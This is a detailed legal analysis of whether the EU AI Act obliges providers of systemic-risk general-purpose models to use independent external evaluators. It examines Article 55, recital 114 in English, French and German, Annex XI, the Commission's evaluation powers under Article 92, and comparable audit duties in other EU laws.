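# Whether the EU AI Act requires independent external evaluation of systemic-risk AI models

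## The models, the duties and the kinds of outside testing

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of it concerns AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, the large models that a company trains once and that are then used in many products. Companies that provide the most capable models have the heaviest duties under that chapter and must evaluate those models for risks of large-scale harm. The question is whether a company's own staff may do all of that evaluation or whether the company must bring in people from outside.

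No article of the Act expressly requires a provider (the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market) to use outside evaluators. The express commitment to use them is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document of 10 July 2025 that providers can sign as a way of showing that they comply with the Act. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers, has since moved closer to reading the Act itself as giving outside evaluators a role. In the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October 2026, the office called their involvement "a key element" in assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and cited Article 55(1)(b) of the Act. It did not say that a provider who uses no outside evaluators breaks the law.

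The question matters mainly for providers that have not signed the Code, since signatories have already promised to use outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign (CSET, 2025).

### Which models the duties cover

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), according to the Commission notice reprinted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). Smaller and cheaper variants of a qualifying model count too.

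Only some of these models carry systemic risk in the Act's sense, and only their providers have a legal duty to evaluate them. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as of 27 July 2026, a model can qualify in two ways. It qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which technical tools such as benchmarks are supposed to establish, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make this decision on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Annex XIII lists the criteria for the decision, and the Commission has explained in its answers to frequent questions that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

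Because benchmark results are easy to dispute, Article 51 also presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the boundary for general-purpose models. Providers can contest this, but according to DLA Piper's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), they must show from the model's actual capabilities that it presents no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also change the threshold as training methods improve. In summer 2025, CSET listed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples of models in this class.

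Classification therefore depends on what a model can do and how much computation it took to train, not on whether anyone outside the company has tested it.

### The AI Office and the six articles that matter most

The AI Office sits inside the Commission's directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology, so its decisions are legally the Commission's. It supervises providers of general-purpose models directly, while national authorities look after most other AI systems. Six articles define its relationship with a provider of a systemic-risk model:

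- Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.
- Article 55 adds four duties for systemic-risk models: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyber and physical attack.
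- Article 56 provides for codes of practice. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the Code as a placeholder until technical standards exist, which it expected to take three years or more.
- Article 91 lets the Commission require documents and information from a provider.
- Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself.
- Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider.

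The dispute over outside evaluators is about Article 55, which CSET called "relatively vague" on how providers should carry out its duties. The duty to evaluate the model is in Article 55(1)(a), but the AI Office's October statement relies on Article 55(1)(b), the duty to assess and mitigate risk. The statement therefore more directly supports the argument that proper risk assessment includes outsiders than the argument that "evaluation" means evaluation by outsiders.

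### Three things called external evaluation

Writers on the Act use "external evaluation" for three arrangements with different legal bases. Much of the confusion about whether the Act "requires audits" comes from treating the three as one.

Independent external evaluation is testing by outsiders whom the provider engages but does not control. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the AI Office invited experts to a workshop on the qualifications and independence of such evaluators. The office uses "independence" to mean freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. This condition is demanding for an evaluator who works at the provider's invitation, and workshop participants suggested clarifying the criteria for scoring financial and management independence.

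A more intensive version is called embedded evaluation. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026, the AI Office defined it as giving qualified outsiders employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The office has scheduled a workshop on the practice for January 2027. Embedded evaluators work among the provider's employees but remain external, so the legal question is still whether a provider may do without them.

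Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model after consulting the European AI Board, on which the member states sit. The AI Office may do this to check a provider's compliance when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf. It can demand access to the model through an API (a software interface for querying it) or other technical means, including source code. Before demanding access, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards.

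Outside firms can also take part in the AI Office's evaluations, which makes the labels for kinds of testing confusing. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reports that the AI Office has engaged the consulting firms Capgemini and Wavestone and the French national testing laboratory LNE for work that includes technical assessments on demand. All three are external to the model's provider, but they work for the regulator. The article also suggests that the arrangement could lead to mandatory technical audits before release. Article 92 does not make an evaluation a condition of release. It says the AI Office "may" conduct one in the two situations above, and the provider's role is to give access.

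The AI Office itself separates the two. A disclaimer in its June call excluded from the workshop any requirements for the scientific panel or for experts the Commission appoints. Article 55 places its duties on the provider, so a possible future Commission evaluation does not relieve the provider of evaluating its model now.

Certification, or audit by an accredited body, is familiar from product safety law. A notified body (a testing organisation approved by a national authority) examines a product and issues a certificate. Chapter III of the Act sets up such a system for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or policing, or in regulated products like medical devices. Chapter V, on general-purpose models, has no such system, so a provider of a systemic-risk model needs no certificate before releasing it in the EU.

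The Act expressly gives the Commission the power to evaluate models and does not provide for their certification, so there is little to dispute on either point. People disagree only about whether the Act requires independent external evaluation.

### Which documents bind a provider

The evidence in that dispute comes from documents of very unequal weight. The table sets them out roughly in descending order of legal force.

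| Instrument | Effect on a provider | Where it touches the question |
|---|---|---|
| Article | Binding; a breach can bring a fine | Article 55 |
| Annex | Binding, as part of the Act, within the scope of the article that refers to it | Annex XI, on the documentation a provider must keep |
| Implementing regulation | Binding, but only within the power that an article grants to the Commission | Detailed rules for Commission evaluations and for proceedings on fines |
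| Harmonised standard | Voluntary; a provider that complies with one enjoys a presumption of conformity | A future standard for Article 55 |
| Recital | No duty of its own; courts use it to interpret the articles | Recital 114, which mentions outside testing |
| Guidelines | The Commission's own reading, from which the EU's courts can depart | The July 2025 guidelines on which models and providers the rules cover |
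| Code of practice | Voluntary; signatories may rely on it to show compliance | The Code's Safety and Security Chapter |

The order is only rough because the instruments serve different purposes. A harmonised standard (a technical norm that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request) is far more useful to a company than a recital, since following it is a recognised way to comply. But the recital is better evidence of what Article 55 means, because the legislators adopted it together with the article.

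The Code probably has the most practical effect of the seven, though it has the least legal force. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission and the member states confirmed it as an adequate tool for showing compliance. Most of the relevant providers have signed it, according to an answer the European Commission (2026) published shortly before its enforcement powers were due to begin. CSET says signing brings a "presumption of conformity", which slightly overstates the benefit. Article 55 reserves that phrase for harmonised standards and gives signatories the weaker benefit of relying on the Code to demonstrate compliance.

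The Code is voluntary, so it cannot add to the duties in the Act. If the commitment to use outside evaluators exists only in the Code, a provider that has not signed has no specific duty to use them. But the Code may instead spell out what Article 55 already requires. In that case a non-signatory has to reach the same result another way, because the Act requires a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance. CSET leaned towards this second view in 2025, when it called the Code a useful signal of the depth and rigour that regulators might expect from companies that have not signed it.

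The AI Office's statement of October 2026 ranks below guidelines. It comes from a short notice about a workshop, and the office presented the accompanying report as a description of its current views, which may change as the field develops. The statement is good evidence of how the regulator is likely to approach a provider, but weak evidence of how a court would read Article 55.

### Dates and fines

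The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year the Commission had no power to enforce them, and the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, informal exchanges in which it received information and pressed providers to improve their practices. It still prefers these dialogues, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also had formal powers. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists requests for information, access to models for evaluation, orders to correct or mitigate, and fines. The Commission can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It used its power to request information within the month, and its questions included some about independent external evaluation.

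Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply. Article 111(3) requires them to take the necessary steps by 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments from July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change this date. *Article 111*, an unofficial copy of the amended text, still gives 2 August 2027.

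The extra time applies to the model, not to the company. The four models CSET named all came out before August 2025, so the later deadline applies to them if their providers had placed them on the EU market by then. A model that the same companies first placed on the EU market in September 2025, for example, had to comply from its first day there.

Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage becomes the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million; for a company with a turnover of €100 billion the ceiling is €3 billion. The European Commission's *Article 101* gives four grounds, each of which requires intent or negligence:

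- infringing the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failing to answer a request for information, or answering it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly;
- failing to comply with a measure that the Commission has requested;
- refusing access to a model for a Commission evaluation.

Breaking a commitment in the Code is not itself a ground for a fine. The Commission takes such commitments into account when it sets the amount of a fine, but it must first find an infringement of the Act. A provider that did all its testing in-house could therefore be fined for that choice only if Article 55 required more than in-house testing. The Commission would have to send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply before deciding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union could then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If the provider challenged the fine, the judges would probably have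 to settle what Article 55 requires.

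## The wording of Article 55, recital 114 and Annex XI

All four duties in Article 55(1) fall on the provider. Points (a) and (b), on evaluation and on risk, mention nobody else. Point (c) requires the provider to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities, so the legislators named outside bodies in this article where they wanted the provider to deal with them. An argument that the Act requires outside evaluators therefore has to rest on the meaning of another word, such as "evaluation" or "assess", or on the preamble.

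### Article 55(1)(a): the duty to evaluate

Point (a) begins with the words "perform model evaluation". The Act does not define "model evaluation", and "perform" does not specify who must do the work. A company performs an evaluation when its employees run the tests, and also when it pays a laboratory to run them and takes responsibility for the result. The French "effectuent" and the German "durchführen" also cover both cases.

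The provider must evaluate the model in accordance with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". "Standardised" more naturally describes a procedure with settled steps that somebody else could repeat than one set out in a formal technical standard. The French text in the Journal officiel de l'Union européenne (2024) slightly favours the second reading, because it uses "normalisés" and a technical standard in French is a "norme". The German text of the Council of the European Union (2024) does not, because it uses "standardisierten Protokollen" but calls a harmonised standard a "Norm". Repeatable tests make it easier for an outsider to check a provider's results, but a requirement to use them does not oblige the provider to invite one.

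The phrase describes protocols and tools rather than testers, but it could still bring in outsiders indirectly, because a protocol can specify who runs a test as well as how. If a recognised protocol for testing whether a model helps design a pathogen called for testers from outside the developer, a provider that used only its own staff would not be following it. "State of the art" could have a similar effect through industry practice, but that argument depends on what companies actually do.

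Every evaluation must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", so the provider has to do this testing and leave a record that a regulator can read. An employee can do the testing, because "adversarial" describes what the tester does to the model. Annex XI refers expressly to internal adversarial testing, and the German text uses "Angriffstests" (attack tests), which describes a technique and implies no second party. The French text gives slight support to the idea that the tester must come from outside. It uses "essais contradictoires", and in French legal language "contradictoire" describes a procedure in which each side can contest the other's case.

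Point (a) ends by stating the purpose of the evaluation, "identifying and mitigating systemic risks". These are probably the most useful words in the point for advocates of outside testing, because they set a standard of quality. A provider whose tests could not have revealed a serious risk has not evaluated its model with a view to identifying that risk. If its own staff lack the knowledge to find the risk, testing by them alone is not enough. But the provider can fix that lack of skill by hiring the missing specialist or by engaging an outside firm.

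### Article 55(1)(b): the duty to assess and mitigate

Under point (b), the provider must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". The duty covers risks from a model's development, placing on the market and use. It is broader and less detailed than point (a). The word "possible" means that the provider cannot wait until harm occurs, and "development" means that the duty applies before release. Point (b) does not mention protocols, tools or tests, or who should do the assessing.

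Because point (b) lacks detail, a provider can argue that it assessed the risks by the means it thought best and that nothing in the text rules those means out, while the Commission can argue that a provider that overlooked an obvious danger did not assess it at all.

Recital 110 makes it clearer what an assessment has to cover, because it describes systemic risks. Its examples include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, loss of control over a model, models that copy themselves, and interference with critical infrastructure. Few companies employ experts in all of these. Much of the relevant nuclear knowledge is secret, so a company may have no lawful way to judge how dangerous a model's answer is without a government's help. A provider in that position would have to involve outsiders to comply with point (b).

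That legal consequence is narrow. The provider needs outsiders only where it cannot get the expertise in any other way, and they need not be independent. The expert could be a consultant under the provider's close direction, who would not be independent in the AI Office's sense.

The case for independence rests on a different concern, that a company has reasons not to find faults in a product it wants to sell. Dominik Rehse of ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, and his co-authors propose that independent third parties should test generative AI models with systemic risks to avoid conflicts of interest. They expect a specialised market for such tests to develop, and they also call for more precise rules in the Act. They want regulators to add independent testing, and would have less need to propose it if Article 55 already required it.

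The AI Office's October statement about outside evaluators relied on point (b). Recital 114, the only part of the preamble that deals with outside testing of these models, gives that choice little support. It mentions external testing in its sentence on evaluations, which corresponds to point (a). Its sentence on continuous assessment and mitigation, which corresponds to point (b), gives other examples: risk-management policies, monitoring after release, measures throughout the model's lifecycle, and cooperation with "relevant actors along the AI value chain". Those actors might conceivably include evaluators, but the phrase normally refers to companies that supply, build on or deploy a model.

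### Recital 114 and "as appropriate"

According to the official English text in the European Commission's *Recital 114*, the special duties aim to identify and mitigate systemic risks and to ensure adequate cybersecurity. Under the recital, the Act should therefore require providers to perform "the necessary model evaluations", in particular before a model first goes on the market. These include adversarial testing, "also, as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing".

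The sentence is awkward, and the trouble begins with "also". Every test is either internal or external to the provider, so it is hard to see what internal or external testing could be in addition to. The drafters may have meant ordinary testing on top of adversarial testing, or they may have attached a list of possible testers to the end of a sentence that was already complete. In either case, three features of the grammar matter:

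- "Or" joins the two kinds of testing as alternatives.
- "Independent" belongs to "external" only.
- "As appropriate" comes before both kinds and qualifies them equally. The recital does not treat internal testing as the rule and external testing as the extra, or the reverse.

The phrase has three possible readings. On the *free choice* reading, a provider may freely choose internal or external testing. On the *reviewable choice* reading, the provider first judges which kind is appropriate in the circumstances, and the Commission may find that judgment wrong. On the *both where suitable* reading, the legislators expected providers to do both wherever each is feasible and useful, so a provider needs a reason to leave one out.

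The free-choice reading is the simplest grammatically, since a person who must do A or B complies by doing A. It is also consistent with Article 55, which does not mention external testing, and close to how the technology press first understood the recital. The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* reported that external audits were "not yet provided for in the AI Act" and that the preamble "merely" mentioned internal or independent external testing. The article was comparing the Act with the first draft of the Code, which would have committed signatories to "sufficient independent expert testing" before release, and did not analyse what "as appropriate" adds.

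If providers may choose freely between internal and external testing, the words "as appropriate" in recital 114 add nothing, because "through internal or independent external testing" would already leave the choice to them. A court will usually look for a reading that gives each phrase some effect. The opening of the sentence also weighs against a choice based purely on preference. If providers are to test in order to identify and mitigate systemic risks, "appropriate" most naturally means appropriate to that purpose. A provider that used only its own staff because outsiders were expensive or might leak information would have to explain how its testing still identified the risks.

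Article 55(1)(c) supports the same reading. A provider must report a serious incident to national authorities "as appropriate", and it would be strange if that left the choice to the provider's preference. Whether a national authority should know depends on the incident. The comparison is imperfect, because the phrase in point (c) determines whether one more recipient gets a report, while in the recital it applies to a pair of alternatives. Still, the legislators used the phrase in Article 55 itself for a judgment that depends on the facts.

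Reading recital 114 as giving providers a reviewable choice between internal and external testing fits its wording. This reading keeps "or" as a true alternative, gives "as appropriate" a function and ties the choice to the aims of the sentence. However, neither the recital nor Article 55 explains when external testing becomes appropriate. Under Article 56, the AI Office is to aim for codes whose risk measures are proportionate to the risks and take account of their severity and probability. Under recital 109, compliance should be proportionate to the type of provider. One could build a rough test from these provisions, in which external testing becomes more appropriate as the possible harm grows, as the provider's own expertise decreases and as its resources increase. But the provisions concern compliance in general, and a provider could fairly object that no legal text applies them to the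 choice of tester.

Two arguments support the "both where suitable" reading, but neither settles the question. The first is that "also" is a word of addition. However, it introduces the whole phrase, internal testing included, so it cannot show that external testing comes on top of internal testing. "Or" is also an odd word for an expectation of both. The second argument is that every serious developer tests its own models, so the legislators had little reason to mention external testing unless they wanted something more. It is equally plausible that they mentioned it to make clear that a provider can rely on external testing, for example if it is a small company without its own red team.

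### The French and German texts

EU laws have the same force in every official language, and the Court of Justice held in *CILFIT* (1982) that interpreting them involves comparing the versions. A provider therefore cannot base its argument on an English idiom that other versions do not share. The wording of the disputed phrase is similar across the versions but not identical.

| Language | Words of recital 114 | Literal English |
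|---|---|---|
| English | "also, as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing" | |
| French | "ainsi que, le cas échéant, au moyen d'essais internes ou externes indépendants" | as well as, should the case arise, by means of internal or independent external tests |
| German | "gegebenenfalls auch im Rahmen interner oder unabhängiger externer Tests" | if the case arises, also in the context of internal or independent external tests |

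The English, French and German versions all use "or", and in each the "as appropriate" condition applies to internal and external tests alike. This counts against the reading that providers must do both kinds of testing where suitable, which needs at least one version to treat external testing as an addition to internal testing. The French "ainsi que" ("as well as") is more plainly additive than "also", but it still adds internal and external testing as a pair to adversarial testing. The French "indépendants" could grammatically describe the internal tests too, which would mean that a provider's own testers had to be independent. The English and German word order rules this out.

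The condition itself is harder to interpret. "Le cas échéant" and "gegebenenfalls" both literally depend on a case arising, which sounds more like a fact than a preference. The French text in the Journal officiel de l'Union européenne also uses "le cas échéant" in Article 54, where a provider's representative in the EU must check that the provider has met its duties under Article 53 and, "le cas échéant", Article 55. Whether Article 55 applies depends on the model, not on the representative's preference. In Article 55(1)(c), however, the same French and German expressions correspond to "as appropriate" in the English. So far, this favours reading the condition as a reviewable choice.

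But both expressions can also mean "if any". A form may ask for the names of your children, "le cas échéant", meaning the names of any children you have. On that reading, recital 114 says that providers should evaluate their models, including by external tests if there are any, and providers again have a free choice. This is the best linguistic argument for the free choice reading, but it is stronger in French and German than in English, because "as appropriate" does not naturally mean "if any".

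The French wording does not settle how its translators understood the condition in recital 114. In recital 116, on whom the AI Office may consult about codes, they used "selon qu'il convient", roughly "as is fitting", and the same words appear in recital 133 on techniques for marking AI-generated content. They did not use this phrase in recital 114, which might suggest that they read the condition there as a question of whether such tests occur rather than whether they are suitable. But the German text uses "gegebenenfalls" in both recital 114 and recital 116, so the French variation could be a matter of style and is too weak to support a legal argument.

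Comparing the languages therefore weakens the "both where suitable" reading more than the other two. The "reviewable choice" reading still fits best overall, because it suits the English wording and is a normal meaning of the French and German, but the "free choice" reading remains arguable.

### Annex XI: the documentation duty

Annex XI, unlike the recital, is binding. Article 53(1)(a) requires providers to include at least the information in the annex in their technical documentation and to give that documentation to the AI Office on request. Section 2 of the annex adds items for systemic-risk models, the first of which is a detailed description of the provider's evaluation strategies and their results, based on available public protocols and tools or on other methods.

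The second item requires, "where applicable", a detailed description of the measures for conducting "internal and/or external adversarial testing", such as red teaming, and of model adaptations, such as alignment and fine-tuning. The French text uses equivalent wording, "le cas échéant" and "internes et/ou externes".

"And/or" covers a provider that tests only internally, one that uses only outside testers, and one that does both, and the annex calls for each to describe what it did. If Article 55 obliged every provider to use outside testers, one would expect the annex to require a description of external tests in every case. The item is thus strong evidence against a universal duty. It also bears on the reading that providers must do both kinds of testing where suitable, because the drafters wrote "and/or" in the annex to include the combination but wrote "or" in recital 114.

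A provider cannot use the words "where applicable" to avoid describing adversarial testing altogether, because Article 55(1)(a) requires such testing for every systemic-risk model. The words probably apply to the individual items listed, so a provider with no external tests has nothing to describe under "external".

Annex XI does not show that internal testing is always enough, though. It requires a provider to document its evaluations, but it does not determine whether they were adequate. A provider could complete the annex fully and truthfully, describing only internal tests, and still have evaluated its model badly. The Commission can see from the documentation whether the provider chose internal or external testing, which it needs to know if that choice is open to review.

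Annex XI also refers to "external" testing, where recital 114 refers to "independent external" testing. A contractor who works to the provider's instructions and needs its approval to report a result could be external in the annex's sense without being independent. Evidence that a provider conducts external adversarial testing therefore does not by itself show that the model has had independent external evaluation.

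Under Article 53(6), the Commission can amend Annex XI in light of technological developments by delegated act (a legal act it adopts under a power the law gives it). It could probably ask providers to document how independent their testers were, or to give reasons for using none. It could hardly use this power to create a duty to use outside testers, because a delegated act can change only the non-essential parts of a law, and the duty to evaluate is in Article 55, not the annex.

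### What a recital can do

Even the most demanding reading of recital 114 matters only if a recital can affect what Article 55 requires, and the Court of Justice has set fairly clear limits on that. In *Casa Fleischhandel* (1989) it held that a recital may help interpret a legal rule but cannot itself be one. In *Nilsson* (1998, case C-162/97) it held that the preamble to an EU act has no binding legal force and cannot justify a departure from the act's provisions. It confirmed this in *Puppinck* (2019) and repeated from earlier judgments that nobody can rely on a preamble to interpret a provision in a way clearly contrary to its wording.

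The Commission would therefore have to base any finding of infringement on Article 55(1)(a) or (b), and could use recital 114 only to interpret that article.

The limit in *Puppinck* does not prevent recital 114 from guiding the interpretation of Article 55. The article does not say who must do the testing, so reading it to require outside testing for some models is not clearly contrary to its words. It is harder to decide whether that reading explains the article or adds to it. A provider could argue that the article lists specific requirements and that a rule about who does the testing would be a new one. The Commission could reply that the same sentence of the recital places evaluations "in particular" before first release, and that Article 55(1)(a) does not mention timing either. A lawyer who relies on the recital to show that testing should come before release cannot dismiss it as irrelevant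 to who does the testing.

The Commission's argument is valid up to a point, but recital 114 contains no general duty to use independent outside evaluators. A court that gave the recital its full weight would conclude that providers should test internally or through independent outsiders, as appropriate. At most, the recital could support a finding that internal testing was not appropriate for a particular model and that the provider's evaluation therefore fell short of Article 55.

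The standard is even stricter for a fine. In *Könecke* (1984) the Court held that even a penalty outside criminal law needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis. A provider fined solely for using no outside testers would cite that judgment, and an awkward phrase in the preamble that could mean three things would be a weak response. The Commission would be safer if it identified a specific failing in the evaluation.

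### A provider that tests only in-house

Suppose a company places a new systemic-risk model on the EU market in November 2026. It has a large internal red team with specialists in biology, cybersecurity and the behaviour of autonomous systems. The team reports to a manager outside the product division, attacks the model for two months before release, follows recognised protocols and writes everything down. The company fixes the problems the team finds, and nobody from outside the company takes part at any stage.

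The company has done what Article 55(1)(a) requires on its face. It has evaluated the model using suitable protocols, and it has conducted and documented adversarial testing. It has also assessed and mitigated risks under point (b), and it can complete its Annex XI documentation by describing its internal tests. Whether this is enough depends on how "as appropriate" in recital 114 is read, and on whether a court lets the recital influence the article.

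| Reading of recital 114 | Does the company breach the Act? | What it has to be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | No | That its evaluation was sound and that it documented it |
| Reviewable choice | Not by that fact alone; yes if this model needed outside testing | Why its own staff were enough for this model and its risks |
| Both where suitable | Probably, unless outside testing was unsuitable | A reason for leaving outsiders out, such as the lack of a qualified evaluator |

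Suppose instead that the red team has no biologist, and the company tests the model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens with a public set of multiple-choice questions and gets a reassuring score. The company has a problem on every reading, because its evaluation could not identify one of the risks the Act covers. On the free choice reading, it can still choose its own remedy, such as recruiting a biologist. On the reviewable choice reading, it can recruit one if that would close the gap, but if the missing knowledge exists only outside the company, external testing becomes the appropriate kind of evaluation.

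The free choice and reviewable choice readings therefore give the same result more often than one would expect from their names. They differ when the internal team is fully competent and the only objection is that it is internal. Suppose the same red team had cleared the company's previous model, and outside researchers found a serious danger in that model within days of its release. The Commission could argue that the company's own judgment had proved unreliable and that independent testing was now appropriate, even though nobody on the team lacked skill. The company could ignore that argument on the free choice reading, but on the reviewable choice reading it would need an answer, such as that it had found the cause of the earlier failure and changed its methods. If it had not signed the Code, it would have to persuade the Commission under Article 55(2) that its means of compliance were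 adequate.

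## How EU law words a duty of independent checking elsewhere

Article 55 leaves much more room for dispute about who should test a model than some other EU provisions do. The AI Act itself requires an outside body to assess some products before they go on sale, and two 2022 laws, one on online platforms and one on the digital security of financial firms, expressly require outside auditors or testers. A provider that tests only in-house can argue that legislators would have worded Article 55 more like these provisions if they had wanted to require outside testers. This is a good argument, but not as strong as it first seems.

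### Notified bodies for high-risk systems

Chapter III of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to have it checked against the Act's requirements, in a conformity assessment, before selling it. Article 43 determines who does the checking. For biometric systems, such as those that identify faces at a distance or infer emotions, the provider can choose between assessing the system itself and involving a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards or the common specifications that the European Commission can issue in their place. If neither exists, or the provider has applied a standard only in part, a notified body must assess the provider's quality management system and technical documentation.

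For the other sensitive uses in Annex III, which include recruitment and education, Article 43 requires internal control, "which does not provide for the involvement of a notified body". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus, rewrote the rule for regulated products such as medical devices. Their manufacturers follow the procedure in the product's own legislation, and an AI safety component alone does not oblige them to choose an outside assessment. A company can therefore determine from Article 43 whether it needs an outside assessor, and which kind.

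Article 55 differs most from the rules for biometric systems when no harmonised standard exists. The provider of a biometric system must then go to a notified body, unless it applies available common specifications. The provider of a systemic-risk model can follow an approved code of practice or demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance to the Commission. The legislators expected that standards might be missing in both cases, but they required an independent assessor only for biometric systems.

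They also let the Commission extend outside assessment later. Under Article 43(6), it can adopt delegated acts that require notified bodies to assess the other Annex III systems, after considering how well internal control works and whether the notified bodies have enough capacity. The Omnibus restates the full list of articles that the Commission can supplement or amend by delegated act, which includes Article 43(6) but not Article 55.

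The difference can affect a single company. Suppose a provider builds a system for reading shoppers' emotions on top of its own systemic-risk model. Once the high-risk rules for Annex III systems apply, in December 2027, it will need a notified body to assess the system unless it has applied the relevant standards or specifications. Under a new paragraph of Article 75, the AI Office will be responsible for that assessment, the Commission will entrust the work to a notified body, and the provider will pay. The underlying model may pose far greater dangers but needs no such assessment.

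### When the Commission can evaluate a model

The Act's express provision on outside checking of models is Article 92, which lets the AI Office evaluate them itself, either to assess compliance or to investigate systemic risks. The AI Office can investigate systemic risks without suspecting that the provider has broken the law.

The detailed rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The European Commission can evaluate a model before deciding whether to open proceedings for a fine.

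Suppose the AI Office asks a provider for its tests of a model's hacking abilities and receives a two-page summary with no test records. An evaluation could then go as follows:

1. The AI Office may begin with a structured dialogue, but it does not have to.
2. The Commission adopts a decision requesting access to the model. The decision must state its legal basis, its purpose and reasons, the time limit and the fines for refusal, and specify the technical means of access. It may also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, so that a slow connection does not ruin the tests.
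3. The Commission runs the evaluation with its own staff or appoints independent experts to do it.
4. If the results point to an infringement, the Commission can open proceedings. A provider that receives preliminary findings has at least 21 days to reply in writing.

The access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, but besides the source code it may include the model's weights (the numbers that training has produced), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a conversation. The Commission can ask for everything that the provider's own employees can access, and for more. It can also require the provider to switch off logging of what the evaluators do, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. This matters for tests of dangerous capabilities, because a provider that could read the questions could train the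 model to answer them safely.

### Who the Commission's experts are

The Commission normally chooses its experts through a public call for expressions of interest, and can build a standing list from the responses. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use a procedure under the EU's financial rules. All the experts must meet the panel's membership conditions. *Article 68*, an unofficial copy of the provision, lists expertise in AI, independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and the ability to work diligently.

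To judge independence, the Commission considers whether the expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with a provider. It also considers any contracts the expert has had with the provider under evaluation or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. Earlier evaluations for the Commission are another factor, although the implementing regulation does not specify whether they count for or against the expert. The expert must make a declaration of interest and stay independent throughout the appointment. The provider can submit reasoned objections, and the Commission may end the appointment if these objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the conditions.

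These factors do not automatically disqualify anyone, but they are in tension with providers hiring outside evaluators. If a laboratory tested a model for its developer in June, the Commission must take that contract into account when considering the laboratory for appointment in October. Few organisations can do this work, so each one that a provider hires leaves fewer that are clearly free to work for the Commission. The legislators evidently did not design Article 92 around evaluators who already work for providers.

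### Why this power does not oblige a provider to hire evaluators

Article 92 mainly requires the provider to supply the information and access that the Commission requests. The Commission decides whether to evaluate, chooses the experts who work on its behalf, and receives their results. Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires the provider to pay these experts, whereas the new rule on assessing high-risk systems makes the provider pay the notified body directly. A provider can therefore comply with Article 92 without engaging an outside evaluator.

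The Commission does not have to use outside experts either. Under Article 92(2), it "may decide to appoint" them. This is weak evidence about Article 55, however, because the Commission's own staff are already external to the provider.

The paragraph on structured dialogue is a little more useful to a provider. It describes the AI Office gathering information on the "internal testing of the model", internal safeguards and other internal procedures, and does not mention external tests. The legislators seem to have assumed that a provider would have internal testing to discuss. That assumption fits both a provider that relies on its own staff and one that also uses outsiders, since the second would normally test its model internally too.

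A provider would go too far if it argued that Article 55 need not contain an outside check on models because Article 92 already provides one. The AI Office may never evaluate a particular model, or may do so only after the model has been on sale for a year, while the provider's duty to assess risks also covers development. The Commission also could not use Article 92 during the first year in which the duties in Article 55 applied.

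### Yearly audits of large platforms

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, requires independent audits of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 makes these companies undergo the audits "at their own expense and at least once a year", according to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, an unofficial copy of the text. The auditors check whether the companies comply with the law's duties of care and with any commitments they have made under voluntary codes of conduct.

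Article 37 also defines independence. The auditing organisation must not have sold the company other services on the same matters in the year before the audit, and must promise not to do so in the year after. It cannot audit the same company for more than ten consecutive years or accept a fee that depends on the result. It must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is positive, the company has a month to adopt a report that explains how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justifies not doing so.

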